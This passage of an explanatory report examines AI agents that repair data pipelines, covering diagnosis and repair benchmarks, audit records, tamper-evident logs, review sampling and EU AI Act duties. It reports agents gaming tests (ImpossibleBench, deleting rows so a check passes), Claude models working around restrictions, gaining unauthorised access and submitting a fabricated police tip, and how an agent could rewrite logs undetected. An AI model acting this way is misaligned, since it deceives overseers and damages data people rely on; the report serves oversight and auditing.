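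Like the shop's lucky restart, such answers can make an agent look more reliable than it is. If an agent has correctly blamed a renamed column ten times because the error message named the column, those successes are weak evidence of how it will handle a column that keeps its name but changes its meaning.

Accuracy also fell as the number of steps between the fault and the symptom grew, almost to zero at five steps, though few cases had that many. Renamed columns and missing values in the source data remained hard for every model. In a smaller trial, three published agent programs running the old GPT-4o mini never found the source of missing values. Those with access to the incident tracker did not open it, even though it held a user's report of the problem.

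*PipeLens* (Hasan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests possible causes of a problem by changing the pipeline, running it again and checking whether the result improves. It learns from earlier runs which changes are worth trying. In the paper's example, a bookseller's pipeline identifies when two vendors list the same book. After a new vendor adds books in other languages, the pipeline's accuracy score falls to 0.80, below the required 0.87. The remedy is to translate the listings, compare authors as well as titles, and accept looser matches. On four tasks with real datasets, PipeLens found working repairs with fewer trial changes than competing methods.

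This kind of experiment is much better evidence than a fluent explanation, but it only works when there is a score to improve. The bookseller can compare results against a list of known duplicates. The shop had nothing similar for its two tax columns, and the job runs with either, so trying both would not show which is correct.

In May 2026, IBM and the research company Artificial Analysis published *ITBench-AA*, which is based on IBM's older ITBench and tests how well agents diagnose faults in cloud systems. The agent reads saved records of an incident and has to name the components that caused it. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score at launch, 47%, according to Artificial Analysis. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

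Microsoft reports a much higher figure for an agent it already uses to help engineers investigate failures in its cloud databases. The agent, described in *SuperDRI* by Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, draws on a map of problems and remedies extracted from more than 1,300 past incidents. It reached a mitigation in over 90% of 61 incidents left out of that map. The queries it writes are read-only, and it works with the permissions of the engineer who called it, so a mistaken query wastes time but doesn't change the customer's data.

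The two percentages measure different things. SuperDRI could learn from a year of incidents in the same company's systems, and Microsoft counted whether it arrived at a mitigation. ITBench-AA's agents had to name the faulty components in a system they had never seen. A company with good incident records may therefore get better diagnoses than agents achieve on the public benchmarks, at least for problems that resemble earlier ones.

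### Repairing a live system

In *Incident-Arena*, one of the strictest tests of actual repairs, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) ran three full applications, including the open-source shop software Saleor, under simulated customer traffic and broke them in 20 different ways. Each agent had an hour and limited permissions. In October 2026, the best of ten combinations of model and agent program passed 64.3% of its attempts.

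A repair passed only if it met two sets of conditions hidden from the agent. First, the application had to serve new traffic at normal speed for three minutes after the agent stopped. Second, the repair had to survive a restart or a repetition of the original trigger, leave protected data intact and stay within the task's permitted scope. For example, deleting the unprocessed orders in a queue immediately makes a slow system look healthy, but it fails the second set because the orders are lost.

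Older benchmarks often had weaker criteria for a successful repair. ITBench counted a fault as repaired when the alert cleared, so STRATUS could solve many of the benchmark's problems with restarts. Comparing percentages across benchmarks is therefore risky, as is reading a lower score on a newer benchmark as a decline.

An agent can diagnose a fault correctly and still choose the wrong repair. Fu and colleagues cite a 2026 study, R2Act, in which between 39.5% and 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid recovery action. They also cite DBA-Bench, a test on live PostgreSQL databases, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. This is the largest gap between people and machines in any of these studies, but the administrators were specialists working on the system they know best, and a stronger agent might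 narrow the gap considerably.

On SREGym's 90 problems, agents diagnosed the fault correctly 38.1% to 72.6% of the time, depending on the agent and model. Unrelated background faults lowered this rate for every combination that Clark and colleagues tested. The success rate for repairs fell less, because agents often noticed that their first attempt had failed and tried something else.

### Passing the test without fixing the fault

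Any agent that works until a test passes may pass it in a way the test's author did not intend. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) isolates this behaviour with programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. An agent that follows the specification must fail these tests, so every pass shows that the agent violated the specification.

In ordinary tasks, researchers have to look for such cases afterwards. Fu and colleagues cite two programming benchmarks. In SWE-Marathon, 10.2% of runs contained a way around the checking program. In the widely used SWE-bench, 7.8% of patches were counted as correct even though they failed the developers' full set of tests. These patches need not involve a trick, since incomplete tests can also miss honest mistakes, which are just as harmful to anyone who reads the repaired table.

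Later checks can also be wrong. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined code that agents had written for 150 security-related tasks. Stricter checks flagged 252 results that had passed the first two rounds. Human reviewers confirmed 170 of them as silent failures and dismissed the other 82, so about a third of the stricter checks' alarms were false. The tasks were chosen to find silent failures, so the count doesn't measure how common they are.

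The same thing can happen in the shop with an ordinary data test. Suppose the shop's phone app starts to send the customer number as `client_no` instead of `customer_id`. Yesterday's 400 orders were worth €10,000 and came from 320 customers. Forty of those orders, worth €1,500, came through the app from 35 customers who ordered nothing else. These 40 orders now have no customer number, so the test "no missing values in `customer_id`" fails and the pipeline stops. An agent could make the test pass in at least three ways.

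| Repair | Orders | Revenue | Customers | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete rows without a customer number | 360 | €8,500 | 285 | Passes |
| Write "unknown" where the number is missing | 400 | €10,000 | 286 | Passes |
| Read the number from `client_no` | 400 | €10,000 | 320 | Passes |

The first repair is one line of SQL, `WHERE customer_id IS NOT NULL`, which engineers routinely write for good reasons. It removes 10% of the rows, well under ADP-MA's threshold for a warning. Revenue falls by 15%, which the manager could easily mistake for a slow day. From then on the filter removes every app order, so as more customers move to the app, the dashboard makes the business appear to be declining.

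Two more tests would distinguish the three repairs. The first requires the number of orders to be the same before and after cleaning, and the deletion fails it. The second requires every customer number to appear in the customer list, and "unknown" fails it unless the agent adds a customer called "unknown" to the list. The third repair passes both tests, though someone still has to confirm what `client_no` means.

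Deleting the rows could also be right. If the 40 orders were trial purchases by the app's developers, the shop should remove them, and a test that forbids any loss of rows would block that repair. The test can't show whether the orders are real. A safer rule is to move rejected rows to a separate table and report their number and total value. The pipeline can then process the other 360 orders, and an engineer who sees "40 orders, €1,500, all from the app" already has most of the information needed to find the fault.

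Fu and colleagues checked their own tests in a way that a data team could copy. For each task, they confirmed that a known good repair passes and that doing nothing fails, and they had other agents look for ways to cheat. The shop's engineer could put yesterday's fault back into a copy of the data, try each of the three repairs, and see which ones pass. With only the original test, all three would pass, and the engineer would know that the test was too weak before an agent relied on it.

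### How errors grow over a long task

Most of these experiments each measure a single task, but an agent that maintains a pipeline changes the same files repeatedly, and its mistakes can stay in them. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this for 19 models and documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and code.

They ask the model to make a reversible change, such as splitting a ledger into one file per type of expense, and then to undo it by merging the files. A perfect model would return the original document, so the method needs no reference answers. They score how much of the content survives, then continue with another pair of changes. The table shows the scores of five models after 2, 10 and 20 steps. The last column gives the share of runs in which at least one pair of changes lowered the document's score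 by 10 points or more.

| Model | 2 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | Runs with a large loss by step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |

Short trials predicted the results of longer ones poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two steps but were 16 points apart after twenty. In a longer run, GPT-5.4's score fell below 60% by step 100, and the model was still losing content, though more slowly.

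About 80% of the damage came from a few large losses, with nearly perfect steps in between. With GPT-5.4, 13.9% of runs had a large loss in the first pair of changes. If every later pair carried the same independent risk, the share after ten pairs would be 1 − 0.861¹⁰, or about 78%, but the measured share was 55%. The calculation for fifty repairs of Seifert's pipeline assumed the same kind of independence, and here that assumption overstates the risk of at least one error. The failures probably cluster because some documents and changes are much harder than others. A pipeline team can therefore infer little about how an agent will do on hard jobs from its good record on easy ones.

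How far this applies to pipelines depends on what the agent edits. Seventeen of the 19 models handled Python code with almost no loss, which is encouraging for agents that repair a pipeline's code. Losses were far heavier in most of the other fields, so an agent that corrects business records by rewriting them would be a greater concern. Longer documents also lost more. After 20 steps, GPT-5.4 kept 91% of the content of documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), but only 60% for documents ten times as long. The four models that Laban and colleagues tested with tools for reading files and running code did slightly worse with them than without, although the tools were basic.

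The experiment had no data tests between steps, and good tests would stop some of these errors early. The models are also no longer the best available. OpenAI's score after 20 steps rose from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, so newer models may well lose much less. However, results from *CirrusBench* (2026) are consistent with Laban's. Models solved fewer cloud support cases as the number of stages increased, partly because small early mistakes carried forward.

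Agents can also damage work that was already correct. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) distinguishes how often a revision fixes something wrong from how often it breaks something right. In one experiment, a model revised 357 programs that already passed their tests and broke 28 of them, or 8%. With one extra item in the model's input and everything else unchanged, it broke 100. Khurana found a milder form of this in ADP-MA. Switching off the step in which it criticises its own plan raised its score on simple database questions from 61% to 68%, because the criticism had led it to complicate plans that were fine.

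The rate at which agents break correct tables matters a lot when most tables are already right. Suppose a company has 1,000 tables, 50 of them wrong, and asks an agent to review and improve them all. If the agent fixes 80% of the wrong tables and breaks 8% of the right ones, it repairs 40 and damages 76, leaving 86 wrong tables instead of 50. The agent does far less harm if it changes only tables that have failed a reliable test. False alarms still put correct tables at risk, because they send the agent to repair tables that work.

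### What the experiments leave out

Researchers choose which faults to plant, and they tend to plant one at a time. Kwok and colleagues based their ranking on nine kinds of fault in 13 data systems, and note that planted faults do not occur in the same proportions as natural ones. Real pipelines also contain undocumented rules, half-finished migrations and columns whose meaning only one employee remembers. The three engineers disagreed about ELT-Bench's columns, which suggests that some production tables have no agreed correct answer to score against.

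The evidence may also be missing. Benchmarks supply logs and measurements for the agent to read, but *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) points out that in production, when a failure involves several programs using a database at the same time, nobody may have recorded the cause. The agent in that study formed reasonable theories but had no record of which program had been blocking which, and a better model would have lacked that record too.

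Small tests cannot rule out rare disasters. If an agent makes no mistakes in n independent tasks, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. Kothari applies this rule to the zeros in the ArrivalBench results, where no failures in 40 tasks could still mean a failure rate as high as 7.5%. To show that an agent deletes a production database in fewer than one repair in 1,000, a researcher would need about 3,000 repairs without a deletion. Incident-Arena has 20 tasks, and running them repeatedly doesn't add new kinds of fault.

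None of the companies whose agents appear in the earlier sections has published the figure that would help most, which is the share of repairs in deployed systems that ran successfully but were wrong. Such a repair counts as a success under their usual measures, such as the share of incidents closed or the time saved.

A company could estimate this figure itself. Each quarter, it could pick 100 successful repairs at random and have someone recalculate the affected tables from the raw data, or compare them with an outside source such as bank statements. If three were wrong, the true rate would probably lie between 1% and 9%. That range is wide, but it would be based on the company's own agent and data. The company would need to have kept the raw data and a record of what each repair changed.

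## What an audit record must contain, and who reads it

To judge a repair months later, a reviewer needs to know what the agent saw, what it changed and who allowed the change. Most companies keep this information in several places. The code's history contains the edit, the scheduler records the failed run, and the cloud provider's log shows which credential was used. The evidence the agent read may survive only in its own trace, if anyone kept it. An audit record puts all of this together for one repair. It is useful only if people can trust it and someone eventually reads it.

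### One repair, field by field

The online shop's paging mistake is a useful test because the re-run was marked successful despite missing orders. On Monday 2 November, the agent lowered the request limit from 1,000 orders to 300, and the job loaded only 300 of Sunday's 400 orders. A complete record of that repair might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Failed run | `load_orders`, run 8841, failed at 02:00 with the message "maximum 300 per request" | What was the agent responding to? |
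| Model and instructions | Exact model version, version 14 of the instructions, version 6 of the tools | Which system made the choice, and has it changed since? |
| Evidence read | Last 200 lines of the log, five earlier runs, the job's source code | What did the agent know, and what did it never open? |
| Identity and credential | Account `repair-agent`, token number 5520, valid from 02:01 to 02:16 | Who acted, and what else could they have done? |
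| Exact change | `limit = 1000` became `limit = 300` in one file, deployed at 02:06 | What is different now? |
| Permission | Repair policy, version 12, rule 3 (one edit to a setting); no person | Who or what allowed it? |
| Tests before | Run fails, 0 orders loaded | How did the fault show itself? |
| Tests after | Run finishes, 300 orders loaded; no comparison with the ordering system's total | By what measure did the repair work? |
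| Tables downstream | `daily_revenue`, `daily_orders`, the sales forecast, the dashboard | Who has to hear about it if it is wrong? |
| Reversal | Restore the old file (the job will fail again) and reload orders from 1 November; possible until 30 January | Can someone undo it, and until when? |
| Later verdict | 10 November, entered by an engineer: wrong, loads only the first page | Was it right? |

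A reviewer can spot the mistake fastest in the evidence row. It shows that the agent read the log and the code but never opened the ordering system's documentation, which explains how to request a second page. Noticing this takes a few seconds and doesn't require reading the agent's whole transcript. Kwok and colleagues kept a similar list of evidence in their DataTrace experiment, which let them see that some correct answers had little investigation behind them. Because logs expire and tables gain new rows, the record should hold copies of short items, such as the error message, and the version number of any table the agent queried.

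The model row must identify the model as well as the product, because one product can use models from several companies. According to Databricks' release notes *June 2026* (2026), Genie Code began on 11 June to use models served through OpenAI on Databricks, as well as the Azure OpenAI and Anthropic models it already used. Two repairs that "Genie Code" made that month could therefore have come from different companies' models. The version of the instructions is just as important. If the team has since told the agent to check for further pages, a reviewer needs to know that this instruction was missing on 2 November. The record must also include what the model wrote, because a language model may answer differently when the same versions are run again.

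The reversal row needs a date because many ways of undoing a change expire. On Databricks, an engineer can by default restore a table for seven days after it is deleted. According to Databricks, a feature that entered preview in June 2026 lets customers set this period to between 7 and 30 days, or to zero.

Wherever possible, the system around the agent should fill in these fields from what it observes. In the design by Eshun and colleagues, the program that carries out approved actions also writes an unchangeable record of each action, including who started it and who approved it. The record can also include the agent's stated confidence and reasons, labeled as coming from the agent. The label is needed because an agent's explanation of itself is weak evidence, as the PocketOS "confession" illustrated.

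Eshun and colleagues also give diagnosis and planning to separate agents, partly so that people can audit each one separately. In the shop's repair, for example, the diagnosis was correct, because the ordering system did limit requests to 300, but the plan was wrong. An engineer who found only a single entry marked "failed repair" might spend a day improving the diagnosis.

The last row stays empty on the night of the repair, and Seifert's table of attempts has no equivalent row. Adding a dated verdict beneath the original entry is better than editing that entry, because a later reader can then see the system's original assessment and how long the error lasted.

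### Standards that could carry the record

Existing standards together cover most of the fields an audit record needs, though no single standard covers them all. A company that invented its own format would have to translate its records for its monitoring tools, its auditors and its next data platform.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many monitoring products support, records a program's work as a trace, which is a tree of timed steps. Its conventions for generative AI give the steps of an agent's work common names. The shop's repair would appear as one `invoke_agent` step, with a step beneath it for each model call and each use of a tool. At the end of 2025 the project still classed these conventions as in development, so names could change between versions. A company that keeps records for years should store the conventions' version number with them.

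Two common settings can leave such a trace nearly useless for an audit. By default, the conventions leave out the text of prompts and replies, which may be long or private. An investigator would then know that the agent called the model six times but not what it had read. Many teams also keep only a fraction of their traces to save money. A 5% sample is enough to measure how fast a system runs, but it has a 95% chance of omitting the repair somebody needs to examine.

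OpenLineage records which data each job used and produced. Each time a job starts, finishes or fails, it sends an event with the run's identifier and the tables it read and wrote. A program can use these events to work out that the 300 orders reached the dashboard and the forecast. OpenLineage is an LF AI & Data Foundation project with "graduated" status, the foundation's highest level of maturity. Teams can attach extra blocks of information to an event, so the shop could add the agent's identity and the rule that allowed the repair, but other companies' tools would not be able to interpret the shop's own blocks.

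To record the exact change, software companies increasingly use signed provenance, a statement of how a file was produced, with a digital signature that anyone can check. The in-toto project defines a format for these statements, each of which contains a fingerprint of the file, a description of what happened to it, and the signature of the system that issued the statement. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation declared in-toto a graduated project in 2025. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) builds on in-toto by defining increasingly strict levels for how a company produces its software. Version 1.2, from November 2025, added levels for source code, the highest of which requires two people to review a change.

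Signed provenance would let the shop prove that the code running on Monday morning came from a particular edit and a particular release system, but not that the edit was right. The `limit = 300` edit would have had a valid signature. Provenance also doesn't help when an agent sends a command straight to the cloud provider, as the PocketOS agent did, because the command bypasses the release system that signs things.

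The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets requirements for audit records instead of formats. Its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, binds US federal agencies, and many companies follow it voluntarily. One control, AU-3, requires a record to show what happened, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and who was involved. Other controls cover protecting records from alteration (AU-9), making it hard for someone to deny an action later (AU-10), and reviewing the records (AU-6). NIST wrote these controls for computer systems in general, so AU-3 has nothing that matches the rows for model version or evidence read.

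NIST has begun to adapt its work to agents. In 2025 it proposed versions of the catalogue for AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. In February 2026 it launched an initiative on standards for agents, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and get permission to act. Among other questions, the centre asked how to log an agent's actions so that others can verify them. The concept paper sets no requirements that a company could follow when building an audit record.

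Combining these standards works only if every part of the record carries the same identifier for the repair. Otherwise an investigator has to match entries by time, which is easy when one job fails in a night but close to guesswork when 60 fail at once and an agent repairs them all within ten minutes.

### What a Databricks table stopped recording

On 22 June 2026, Databricks announced that its system table `system.access.assistant_events` now records only the requests that users submit to Genie Code. Databricks said it had stopped logging background and automated requests there on 7 May.

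The change removes only the table's entries for autocomplete, suggested quick fixes and automatic renaming, which the software generates while somebody is working. Requests in agent mode, in which Genie Code carries out tasks itself, still appear. Databricks presents the change as a correction, because unrequested suggestions had inflated the usage figures. The main risk is that someone comparing April with June will mistake the drop in entries for a fall in use.

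A more serious limitation is that each row in the table represents one message from a user, sent either in the Genie Code window or in the assistant inside a notebook cell, according to Databricks' *Genie Code system table reference*. If an engineer writes "find out why revenue is low and fix it", Genie Code may run thirty queries and edit four files, but the table gains only one row. Since August, customers have also been able to try running Genie Code as a step in a scheduled job. Nobody types a message in either place during those runs, so an auditor can't count on finding them in the table.

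Other tables hold much of the remaining information. Databricks' *Audit log reference* lists events from across the platform, and another table keeps a history of SQL queries. Databricks also stores which columns feed which others and the results of its data quality checks, including which tables a problem affects. The table below shows where an auditor might look for records of the shop's repair.

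| What happened | Where to look | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer asked Genie Code for a repair | Genie Code events | One row per message, however many actions follow |
| The agent ran SQL | Query history | The query may appear under the engineer's name |
| The agent ran code in a notebook | Audit log, detailed events | The team may never have switched these on |
| The repair changed what feeds `daily_revenue` | Column lineage | Databricks deletes entries after 395 days |
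| Too few orders arrived | Data quality results | Covers only tables with monitoring enabled |
| Someone accepted an autocomplete suggestion | The code's own history | Nothing separates it from what the person typed |

The setting for detailed events is worth checking before anything goes wrong, because turning it on later cannot recover events that were never logged. These events are off by default, according to a 2024 version of Microsoft's *Audit log system table reference*, which covers Azure Databricks. The 395-day retention period may also be too short, since some legal retention periods last several years.

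An auditor can piece together most of a repair from these sources, provided the agent worked under its own account.

### How to reveal a changed record

All the tables in that list are stored on the platform where the agent works. An agent with wide access could alter or delete log entries, even without a bad motive. It might clear old logs because a disk was full, or "correct" an entry that looked wrong. Eshun and colleagues write that a team must treat the audit trail as a security control.

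A cheap technique makes such changes visible. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character in the text produces a completely different one. In a hash-linked log, the fingerprint of each record also covers the fingerprint of the record before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is the text of record n, hₙ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. The example below uses the shop's three linked mistakes, with invented fingerprints shortened to four characters.

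| Record | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Order limit changed from 1,000 to 300 | 9c2e | 51ab |
| 42 | Minimum daily orders changed from 350 to 250 | 51ab | e07d |
| 43 | Forecast training period cut from a year to a week | e07d | 38f4 |

Suppose an agent rewrites record 42 to read "no change", which changes the record's fingerprint from e07d to b613. Record 43 still contains e07d, so a program that checks the chain reports a break between the two records. To hide the edit, the agent would also have to recalculate record 43 and every record after it.

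An agent with write access to the whole log could change a record and recompute every later fingerprint in a fraction of a second, and the new chain would be consistent. The shop therefore has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere the agent cannot write. A small program might send it every hour to a separate cloud account or to the company's accountants. If the copy made on Sunday at four shows 38f4 for record 43, and the chain now has a different fingerprint there, someone has changed the log since then.

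Hourly copies leave up to an hour in which an agent could rewrite recent entries unnoticed. Append-only storage prevents this because it accepts new records but blocks changes and deletions until a set date. The S3 feature that a commenter recommended to Grigorev works this way. The logging program needs its own credential for this storage, and the agent must not have it. It makes sense to use the chain as well, since it reveals tampering if the lock fails or an administrator removes it.

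To find actions that the system never recorded, someone has to compare the log with an independent source. If the code's history shows five edits by `repair-agent` in one night and the audit log shows four, one repair bypassed the logging program. A stricter design writes a record before each action and blocks the action if the write fails. However, a broken log then stops all repairs, perhaps on a night when many jobs need them.

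Databricks "highly discourages" customers from moving audit logs off its platform because the logs can expose sensitive data. The advice is reasonable, but following it leaves customers dependent on Databricks for evidence about its own agent. Customers can avoid most of this conflict by keeping the full records on the platform and exporting only their fingerprints, which are a few characters long, contain no customer data, and still reveal any later change to the records.

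### How many repairs someone has to read

Someone still has to read a trustworthy log, but nobody will read every repair if an agent makes hundreds a week. The reader has to choose a sample, and can calculate its size with simple arithmetic.

Suppose a share p of all repairs is bad, and a reviewer picks n of them at random. The chance that every one of the n is good is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one bad repair, this has to fall to 0.05 or less, so

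n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

With p at 3%, the answer is 98.4, which means 99 repairs. The last column of the table assumes ten minutes for each.

| Share of repairs that are bad | Repairs to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 16.5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 hours |

As an agent improves, a team has to read more to find its remaining mistakes. If the agent's error rate falls from 3% to 1%, the team has to read about three times as much for the same chance of seeing a mistake.

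The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad repair. A reviewer who catches only half has to review 199 repairs at the 3% rate instead of 99. The testers in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and a reviewer who caught bad repairs at that rate would have to review more than 700. A complete record helps because the missing comparison with the ordering system's total is much easier to spot in a table than in forty pages of transcript. Eshun and colleagues also suggest rotating the review of automatically approved actions, so that no one person gets used to them.

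The sample of repairs has to be random. An engineer who picks the repairs that look interesting will mostly read complicated ones, and could miss one like the shop's wrong repair, which changed a single number in a settings file. The sample should also cover many separate incidents, because reading ten identical repairs of one fault gives little more information than reading one. It should be chosen after the repairs are finished, so that the agent's behaviour can't depend on the choice.

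A small company needs to review fewer repairs. If its agent made 100 repairs last quarter and three were bad, an engineer would have to read 63 at random for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the bad ones, and might as well read all 100.

Reviewing a random sample of repairs can show that an agent makes bad ones, but it won't find most of them. Suppose an agent makes 3,300 repairs a year and 3% of them, or 99, are bad. A reviewer who reads 99 repairs at random will find about three bad ones and miss the other 96 or so. The team can use the sample to roughly estimate how many repairs are bad, but it does little to help them clean up the data unless the three examples share a pattern they can search for in the log.

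Every risky repair needs review because a random sample can miss the few that do serious damage. Suppose 10 of an agent's 2,000 repairs in a year delete data. A random sample of 99 has about a 60% chance of containing none of them, and a reviewer who finds one may do so months after the data was deleted. Reviewing all ten before they take effect would take less than two hours a year. The shop could require this for any repair that deletes data, changes permissions or infrastructure, sends something to an outside company, or weakens a test. Reviewing repairs that weaken tests would have caught the agent lowering the minimum from 350 orders to 250. The 99 random repairs can then come from everything else.

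### A false police tip and other late discoveries

Anthropic's autumn 2026 reports on its own models show how long an action can sit in stored records before anyone notices it. The cases come from evaluations and the company's internal use of Claude. None was reported as a data pipeline repair, but finding one bad action among many records is the same problem.

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour by Claude: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around restrictions on data access, and getting around the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies, which Anthropic notified. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects. According to Fortune's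 *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most were forms of what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent told to get a failed pipeline running again faces the same choice when a restriction blocks the repair.

In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page contained no description.

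The police learned of the tip on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". News outlets reported a delay of two months, although 81 days passed between the tip and the notification. The tip was in the website's records throughout, but the police had no reason to look for it there.

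Checking the model's actions against its instructions would not have found the tip either. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A monitor that flagged everything the model sent to an outside website would have caught the tip, along with many harmless searches.

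Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. AWS similarly stopped its DNS automation in every region before engineers fully understood the fault. However, evaluations without live access cannot test how a model behaves on real websites.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's first search found only three of them because it was limited to about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while preparing transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, staff noticed another set from tests with internet access. That set contained the fourth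 case, which dated from January.

In all four cases, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Anyone who selects records by how a test was supposed to run will tend to miss tests with this fault. The shop should therefore log the outside addresses that an agent actually contacted, as well as its intended network setting. The sampling calculation has the same weakness. If an agent's scheduled runs never enter the table from which a reviewer draws the 99 repairs, the reviewer will not find faults in those runs, however carefully they read.

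Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those, which would have taken a person 85 years at one transcript a minute and 1,800 hours a year. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

Using a model to review the records is sensible when there are too many for any team to read, and companies with many agents will probably have to do the same. But the reviewer was from the same model family as the agents it reviewed, so it may miss the same problems they do. Automated monitors can also miss behaviour that leaves no obvious trace.

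### What logging costs

Storage is the smallest burden of keeping audit records. If the full transcript of a repair takes two megabytes, ten repairs a night add up to about seven gigabytes a year. Storage becomes a problem when the record includes copies of the tables the agent read. Storing a table's version number instead takes almost no space, but then someone has to stop the platform from deleting that version. A company might keep the one-page record for years, the transcript for some months, and old table versions until the next review.

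Personal data are harder to deal with. An agent investigating missing customer numbers may run a query that returns a hundred customers' names and addresses, which then enter the transcript. The audit log becomes a second customer database, probably one that different people can read. If a customer later asks the shop to erase their data, the shop can't remove it from the log, which it deliberately made impossible to change. One solution is to encrypt each customer's details with a separate key before logging them. Deleting the key makes the details unreadable, and the hash chain remains valid because its hashes are computed from the encrypted text, which stays the same.

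Secrets get into logs the same way. The PocketOS agent found a powerful token by reading a file, so a complete transcript of its work, and every copy of that transcript, would have contained the token. Anyone who steals such a log gets working credentials for the systems it describes. The record should therefore identify a token by its number and omit the token itself.

Eshun and colleagues place a filter between the company's systems and the model to remove passwords, tokens, personal data and unneeded log text before they reach the model. This also protects the log, because the agent cannot copy data into it that it never received. Filtering has to happen before the system writes the record, since nobody can remove entries from an append-only log. No filter catches everything, so a team that finds a token in its log should revoke it immediately.

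A filter can also remove evidence that a reviewer needs. The shop's renamed column, `cust_id`, held household numbers instead of customer numbers. If the filter replaces every value with "removed", neither the agent nor the reviewer can see that several customers now share a number. Replacing each value with a consistent code, so that customer 5017 always becomes K82, hides who the customers are but still lets a reviewer count them.

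## What the law requires: the EU AI Act and rules on changes to financial systems

The online shop can decide for itself whether an agent may repair its revenue table at night without review. A bank has less freedom because two kinds of law may apply. The EU's AI Act sets duties for particular uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a loan. Rules on financial systems set duties for changes to those systems, whether a person or software makes them. Neither kind mentions agents that repair data pipelines, so lawyers, auditors and supervisors have to apply wording written for other cases.

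### Acting alone does not make an agent high-risk

The AI Act defines an AI system as one that operates "with varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to produce its output (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*). A repair agent easily fits this definition. But the duties that matter most for a pipeline apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is intended for a use listed in Annex III, or as a safety part of certain products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

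Annex III includes uses in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that Annex III does not cover every system in those sectors. For example, it covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not systems that assess companies or detect fraud.

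The same repair agent could therefore work on two pipelines with very different legal consequences. In the shop, it may rewrite the revenue job every night with nobody watching, and its mistakes may be expensive, but the high-risk duties don't apply because the sales dashboard has no listed use. Evaluating workers' performance is a listed use, so the duties would apply if the shop added a model that used the same tables to rate its sales staff, even if the agent's code and permissions stayed the same.

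Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applicants, and a pipeline refreshes a table of their incomes each night. The scoring model is high-risk under the Act. The repair agent does not assess people, so on the most natural reading it is not itself high-risk. However, some of the bank's duties for the model extend to the data the agent repairs.

An agent that fills in missing incomes with its own estimates is a harder case, because it contributes to the assessment. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but never those that profile people. Estimating a person's income from their job and address might well count as profiling, unlike restoring a renamed column.

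None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* covers its history). The duties for Annex III systems, including credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

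### What the duties would cover in a credit pipeline

Suppose the bank's supplier of income data replaces the column `income` with `income_main`, for a person's main job, and `income_total`, for all their jobs. The nightly pipeline run fails, and the agent maps the old name to `income_main`. An applicant who earns €1,400 a month from one job and €1,100 from another now appears to earn €1,400 instead of €2,500. No value is missing and the run finishes, but people with two part-time jobs start to get lower scores.

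The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* reproduces the definition of a provider as one that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring model is both.

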